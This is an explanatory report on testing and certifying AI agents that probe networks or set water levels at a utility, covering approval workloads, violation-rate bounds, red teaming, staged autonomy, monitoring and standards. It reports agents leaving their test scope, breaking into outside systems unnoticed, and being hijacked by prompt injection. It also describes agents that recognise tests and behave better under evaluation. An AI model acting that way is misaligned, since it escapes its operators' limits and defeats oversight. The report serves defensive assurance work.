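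In either case, separate software detects the plant address in the server's reply and stops the test. It cuts the agent's connection, cancels its account and preserves the log. The tester calls the utility's specialist and the control room. They leave the cable in place until an operator has confirmed that nothing in the plant depends on it, and the engineer unplugs it at midnight.

On Sunday morning, the specialist changes the exposed password and removes the server from the scope. The firm and the utility then decide together to resume. OpenAI's restart in July shows why this decision should be made carefully. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST, NSA and CISA want company executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart such work.

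The agent has not proved that an intruder could have started a pump. On Monday, an engineer can reconnect the cable at a quiet hour, with the pumps under local control, and send one harmless message to test the path. If the message gets through, the utility has enough evidence to remove the connection permanently, so no agent needs to command a live controller.

### Approval at machine speed

People cannot review everything an agent does. If the weekend agent acted once every ten seconds, it would take

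58 × 360 = 20,880 actions.

Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 174 hours, so three people would have to work through the weekend without a break. AI companies face far larger volumes. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that these companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor agents in tests, because there is so much data to examine. The American agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

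Supporters of human approval can reply that only irreversible actions need it. If one action in 500 is irreversible, the tester will receive about 42 requests over the weekend. Spending five minutes on each would take three and a half hours, which is manageable.

Requiring approval just for irreversible actions works only if someone has sorted the actions correctly beforehand, and the same action may be reversible in one situation and not in another. Restarting a utility's SCADA server is usually a brief inconvenience, but during a chlorine alarm it could hide the readings operators need. Copying a customer list leaves the original intact, yet nobody can make the list secret again once it has left the utility. If the rules miss 5% of the 42 irreversible actions, about two will go ahead without review. Requiring approval for everything that nobody has classed as harmless is safer, although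 it produces more requests at first.

If the agent requests approval more often, a tester who has approved 41 harmless actions may approve the next one without reading it. The firm could occasionally insert a fake request that the tester should refuse, to check that the tester is still paying attention.

Slow approval is a more serious problem when an agent defends a network. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. An approval that takes an hour would often come too late. The FBI therefore recommends that people decide before an attack which protections run automatically, who may act without waiting and which decisions stay with the person in charge of the service.

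The weekend test divides decisions similarly, since software can stop the agent immediately but only people can restart it. Defending a plant is harder because stopping something there may be dangerous. The guide is part of Countershift, a 90-day FBI campaign. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the campaign also urges security teams to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. At the utility, those people should include the night-shift operator, who can see which pumps are running and may have no time to wake a manager.

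## Evidence that an agent can be trusted with access

A control, such as a firewall rule, limits what an agent can do. Assurance is evidence, which others can check, that the agent will stay within its limits. When the water utility unplugged its gateway for the weekend test and overlooked a second route into the plant, it had a control but no assurance that the control worked.

### The parts of an assurance argument

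An assurance argument consists of a specific claim, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the two, and a list of events that would require the claim to be withdrawn. The claim has to specify the agent's version, setting and limits, because a statement as general as "the agent is safe" can't be tested. Engineers in the nuclear and railway industries call a full argument of this kind a safety case.

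Suppose the security firm wants to run its testing agent on the utility's office network without a tester on duty. Its argument might look like this:

| Part | The firm's argument |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4 of the agent, with the firm's standard instructions, tries to contact a machine outside its scope in fewer than 1% of jobs on this network |
| Evidence | 300 practice jobs on a copy of the network with no such attempt, and a week of attacks on the agent by an outside team |
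| Assumptions | The copy resembles the real network, the log records every connection, and the model stays the same |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An attempt to leave the scope, a new model or tool, a gap in the log, or a change to the network that the copy lacks |

The firm should write the last row before testing starts, while it doesn't yet know which conditions will prove inconvenient.

The claim also depends on what counts as a violation. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. The actions need not affect anyone outside. An unauthorised payment or command to a motor could count. But the agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so a firm could truthfully report no control incidents even if outsiders had hijacked its agent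 several times. The utility should ask for a separate claim about hijacking.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of a violation in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

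p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 1%, because if the true rate were 1% or higher, the firm would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a violation. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations at that rate in 10,000 runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
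| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. One of the AI Security Institute's runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 30,000 at that price would cost $2.55 million. If each run lasted 58 hours, like the weekend test, doing them all on one copy of the network would take almost 200 years, so the firm would need many copies.

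A single violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. The firm can't fix the agent and keep the 299 clean results, because the repaired agent is a different one. Nor can it test many versions and report only the best. If 20 versions all had a true rate of 1%, each would have about a 5% chance of 300 clean runs, and the chance that at least one looked clean would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The calculation also treats all violations alike. The utility might tolerate a hundred stray connections that the firewall blocks but not one deleted billing database, so it needs a much smaller upper bound for severe violations.

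### When the calculation fails

Test jobs may differ from real ones. Suppose every test job has a permitted solution, but 10% of real jobs do not, and the agent leaves its scope in 5% of those. The firm could run thousands of tests without a violation and still see about 50 violations in 10,000 real jobs. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used a message board mostly to discuss tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which suggests that this difference matters.

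Repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. If the 300 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times, and the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, the firm has closer to ten independent results than 300. The upper bound is then 26%.

The firm also has to restart its count of practice jobs when the model changes. At ten jobs a day, it would take a month to reach 300 and eight years to reach 30,000, and the provider would probably have replaced the model many times by then. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This would reveal a change to the firm's own software, but perhaps not a change to a model that runs on the provider's computers. The firm's contract should therefore fix the model version or require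 notice before it changes.

Even an unchanged model can become less reliable when the plant changes, which CISA calls model drift. If a water utility installs a larger pump, an agent that learned how quickly the old pump filled its water tower may start the new one too early.

The 3/n rule bounds how often the agent fails on inputs like those in the test, so the bound doesn't hold when an attacker picks inputs that make the agent fail. Suppose a certain sentence always hijacks the agent but appears in only one ordinary document in a million. If each test uses one ordinary document, 30,000 tests have a 97% chance of missing the sentence. An attacker who discovers it can use it in every attack.

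### Agents that recognise a test

An agent's behaviour may also depend on whether it takes a job for a test. Practice networks often contain clues that they are not real, such as an invented company name, a hidden flag or unused mailboxes. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation to get a good result, and suggests that one reason is that designers optimise agents for performance on key tests.

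Suppose an agent recognises 90% of practice jobs and always stays in scope when it does. When it takes a job for real, it leaves its scope 2% of the time. In 300 practice jobs, it takes only 30 for real, so the chance of a clean record is

0.98³⁰ = 55%.

The firm would then report an upper bound of 1%. If the agent treated all 10,000 jobs in the following year as real, it would commit an expected 200 violations, twice as many as the bound implies.

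The opposite mistake is also dangerous. In the AI Security Institute's replay study, Mythos 5 attacked while reasoning that its targets were simulated. Evaluators who report a good test result therefore also need to explain whether the agent thought its environment was real. The agent's written reasoning is only partial evidence of this, because an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

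Testers can remove obvious clues that a job is a test and build practice jobs from records of real work. They can also run the same job with and without a clue to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. The utility could also hide a test in a live job, for example by leaving a fake password for an out-of-scope server in a shared folder. The server would be a decoy, so an agent that used the password would damage nothing. This test would be harder for the agent to recognise because everything else on the network would be real.

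### Red teaming

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf, and here that system is the agent and the controls around it rather than the utility's network. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that testers should vary the agent's tools, its autonomy and the presence of other agents. Testers should also sample several responses to the same prompt, because an agent that refuses once may agree on the next attempt.

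One successful attack disproves a claim that the agent cannot leave its scope, but a week without one shows only that these attackers, with this access and this much time, did not find a way to make it do so. The firm should report who the attackers were, what access they had and how long they tried, because a week's work by people who have never seen the agent is weaker evidence than a month's work by specialists with its full instructions.

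The Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies warn that results from current evaluations may change with the scenario or with slightly different wording, and that tests only partly reproduce real conditions. They conclude that such gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". It therefore makes sense to use red teaming to find and fix faults, but not to treat a failed attack as proof of safety.

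### From a simulation to a live plant

CISA's December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology describe testing in stages. Owners start on equipment built for testing, where simple simulations let them try many changes quickly. They then move to more realistic systems outside production, including hardware-in-the-loop setups, which connect real equipment to a simulated process. The AI should enter the live plant only after enough of this testing, and testing should continue there.

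Take the agent that proposes overnight water levels for the utility's tower. Each stage can reveal faults that the previous one would miss:

| Stage | Set-up at the utility | Fault it might reveal | Fault it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | A program that models the tower and pumps | The agent proposes a level that would cause an overflow | A misread reply from a controller |
| Virtual controllers | PLC programs running on ordinary computers | The agent misreads a controller's reply | A real PLC that slows down under extra traffic |
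| Hardware in the loop | A real PLC connected to a simulated tower | The PLC slows down | A valve that the drawings omit |
| Production | One pump station, with an operator approving each change | The missing valve | A fire during a power cut |

*Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, by Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, is an example of early-stage evidence. The researchers built agents to defend groups of small nuclear reactors and tested them on a simulation. A supervising agent directs one agent that looks for flaws and another that proposes repairs. The agent that looks for flaws has read-only access, and fixed rules check requests for unsafe control actions. The researchers compared several language models on depth of reasoning, response speed and cost. Those results could help an operator choose a model for the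 next stage, but they can't show how a real reactor's controllers would respond to the agents' repairs.

Owners without a test plant can follow CISA's suggestion to work with vendors to find out what they tested, such as which operating system versions and protocols. If the vendor tested the agent with a newer PLC than the one at the utility's pump stations, the utility still needs to run its own hardware test.

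### Widening autonomy in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends phased deployment, in which an agent gets more access and independence as evidence accumulates and loses them after failures. The utility might let the water-level agent recommend changes for several months, then carry out changes an operator approves, and finally make small changes on its own.

If the agent makes one recommendation an hour, it makes 3,000 in 125 days. If operators judge none of them dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous recommendations is 0.1%. At that rate, a year of hourly changes could still include about nine dangerous ones. The true bound is higher, because recommendations an hour apart are hardly independent and a trial from January to May includes no summer drought.

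Each step changes the agent's working conditions. An agent that only recommends levels receives no error messages from the PLC, so its record doesn't show how it will react when the PLC rejects a command. The utility should start a new count when it lets the agent send commands, and keep the range of permitted levels narrow at first.

The utility also has to decide in advance what would reduce the agent's autonomy. After six months of good results, managers may be tempted to explain away a bad one. A written rule makes that harder. For example, the agent could go back to only recommending actions whenever an operator has to reverse one of its commands.

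### Monitoring and outside audit

Monitoring in service provides evidence from the jobs that matter, but a run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a violation. If a monitor catches 80% of violations, 300 runs without an alert give an upper bound of

3 / (0.8 × 300) = 1.25%.

If the monitor catches half of the violations, the bound is 2%, and if it catches none, the runs provide no evidence. Anthropic's agents broke into outside systems without anyone noticing at the time, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence until someone has tested the monitor. The utility can test it by staging harmless violations and counting how many raise an alert.

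CISA advises owners to log each AI component's inputs and outputs, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitors that compare the agent's reports with system logs. For example, if the agent reports that it only read a file but the server's log shows a deletion, somebody should find out which record is wrong.

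An outside auditor can check whether the firm has left out bad results. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators, but the value of an audit depends on what the auditor may see, which varies. After their agents' break-ins, Anthropic gave METR wider access than OpenAI did. An auditor who chooses the tests, reads the raw logs and may publish a bad result can tell the utility much more than one who reads only the firm's summary.

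CISA accepts proof of an audit arranged by the vendor in place of an audit by the owner, which is a realistic option for small operators. At $85 each, 300 test runs cost $25,500, or $1,275 per utility if 20 utilities using the same agent split the bill. Each utility would still have to check that the shared tests resemble its own network.

### Standards and certification in late 2026

An owner who can't judge all this evidence might look for a certificate instead, but the American standards that would suit an agent are still mostly plans or drafts. Some of these documents use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use it.

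NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, supports voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research, including new security evaluations. One strand concerns identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers systems that help to establish which agent made a request, but a correctly identified agent can still exceed its authorisation.

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes separate sets of controls for single agents and for groups of agents. As of 20 October, it offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. NIST says organisations will be free to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defences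 against them, to give later standards a common vocabulary.

The most relevant plan for a utility is a NIST profile for AI in critical infrastructure. In an April concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) include both agents and operational technology (OT). They call for rigorous testing, predictable behaviour and safe failure, and their first example is an agent that responds to cyberattacks within tested and verified limits. However, a concept note contains no requirements that an auditor could check. In September, NIST released a draft revision of its main OT security guide that covers water systems in more detail, but the announcement's list of changes doesn't mention AI.

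The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover the period from design to disposal, and one requires security testing. CISA lists the document among the leading AI standards, but warns that international AI standards are broadly aimed at office IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards of industrial plants.

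A company can already obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its work. It doesn't establish how often a particular agent acts outside its assigned scope.

| Document | Covers agents? | Covers OT? | Asks for evidence of behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST control overlays | Yes, in planned parts | Not as a separate use | Agent parts not yet drafted |
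| Sheh and Stanley's planned profile | Yes | Yes | Intends to support testing, but has no requirements yet |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes | Only in passing | Recommends tests, drills and outside evaluators |
| CISA principles | Yes | Yes | Recommends staged tests and monitoring |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | As AI systems in general | Not specifically | Requires security tests, with no maximum violation rate |
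| ISO/IEC 42001 | As AI systems in general | Not specifically | Mainly certifies management procedures |

The American documents are voluntary. Johnson describes the October practices as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the environments where developers test AI, but a developer can ignore them without penalty.

Accreditation of penetration testing has a similar gap. CREST, an international industry body, assesses testing companies' procedures and examines individual testers. Britain's CHECK scheme approves companies to test government systems and requires them to have qualified staff. Both schemes give the utility useful information about the people it is hiring, but they don't show what the company's agent will do when it finds a password for somebody else's server.

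Accrediting the agent would require a practice network containing such a password, planted instructions, and a task with no permitted solution. The certificate would list the agent's version and the number of runs and violations, and would expire when the model changed. It should also include the number of real flaws the agent found, because an agent could avoid violations by doing nothing.

Buyers seem to be adopting agents without waiting for security certificates. *How Can You Trust Agentic AI?* (Lebert, Nguyen and Sanghvi, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 federal IT and security leaders, in which 58% had deployed or were piloting agents but only 28% were very or extremely confident of managing them securely. To expand their use of agents, 56% said they needed better monitoring tools and 20% said they needed outside security certification. That ranking makes sense while the available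 certificates provide so little evidence of how agents behave.

### Aircraft controls and general models

Lebert and colleagues, writing for Booz Allen, argue that aviation shows how to build trust in agents. In 1987, airliners began to use fly-by-wire, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. Many people doubted that software could be trusted with passengers' lives. In response, engineers used several computers of different designs, so that one fault could not disable them all, and set fixed limits on dangerous manoeuvres. They controlled every change to the software, and regulators kept checking the result.

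The analogy supports strong limits around an agent, but it also shows that testing alone is not a practical way to demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation rules generally require that a catastrophic failure occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Certification therefore relies heavily on a written specification of what the system must do, and on checks that the design and software meet it.

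Functional safety, the discipline behind industrial safety systems, works in much the same way. Under its main standard, IEC 61508, engineers specify each safety function. For the utility, one function might require the pump to stop within two seconds of the tower reaching 95% full. An inspector can trace that requirement through the design and test it.

A general model has no comparable specification. The same model may write letters, repair code and break into servers, and nobody can specify the correct response to "find the weaknesses in this network". Lebert and colleagues themselves say that agents' reasoning is often unpredictable. Using several models, as aircraft use several computers, may help less than it seems, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

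Engineers can avoid part of this problem by certifying the limits instead of the model. Suppose the utility's PLC accepts a water level from the agent only if it is a whole-number percentage from 60 to 90. An inspector can try all 101 values from 0 to 100 and confirm that the PLC rejects those below 60 or above 90. The inspector must also check how often the agent may change the level, because switching between two permitted values every minute could wear out the pump. With both limits, the agent may still waste electricity, but its proposals cannot make the tower overflow as long as the PLC and level sensor work.

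A testing agent is much harder to enclose in this way. An inspector can check that a firewall allows only listed addresses, but no simple rule separates a harmless command on a permitted server from one that destroys the server's data. The utility could therefore have better evidence that it can trust an agent that adjusts the water level in its tower than one that tests its office network, even though the first agent controls physical equipment.
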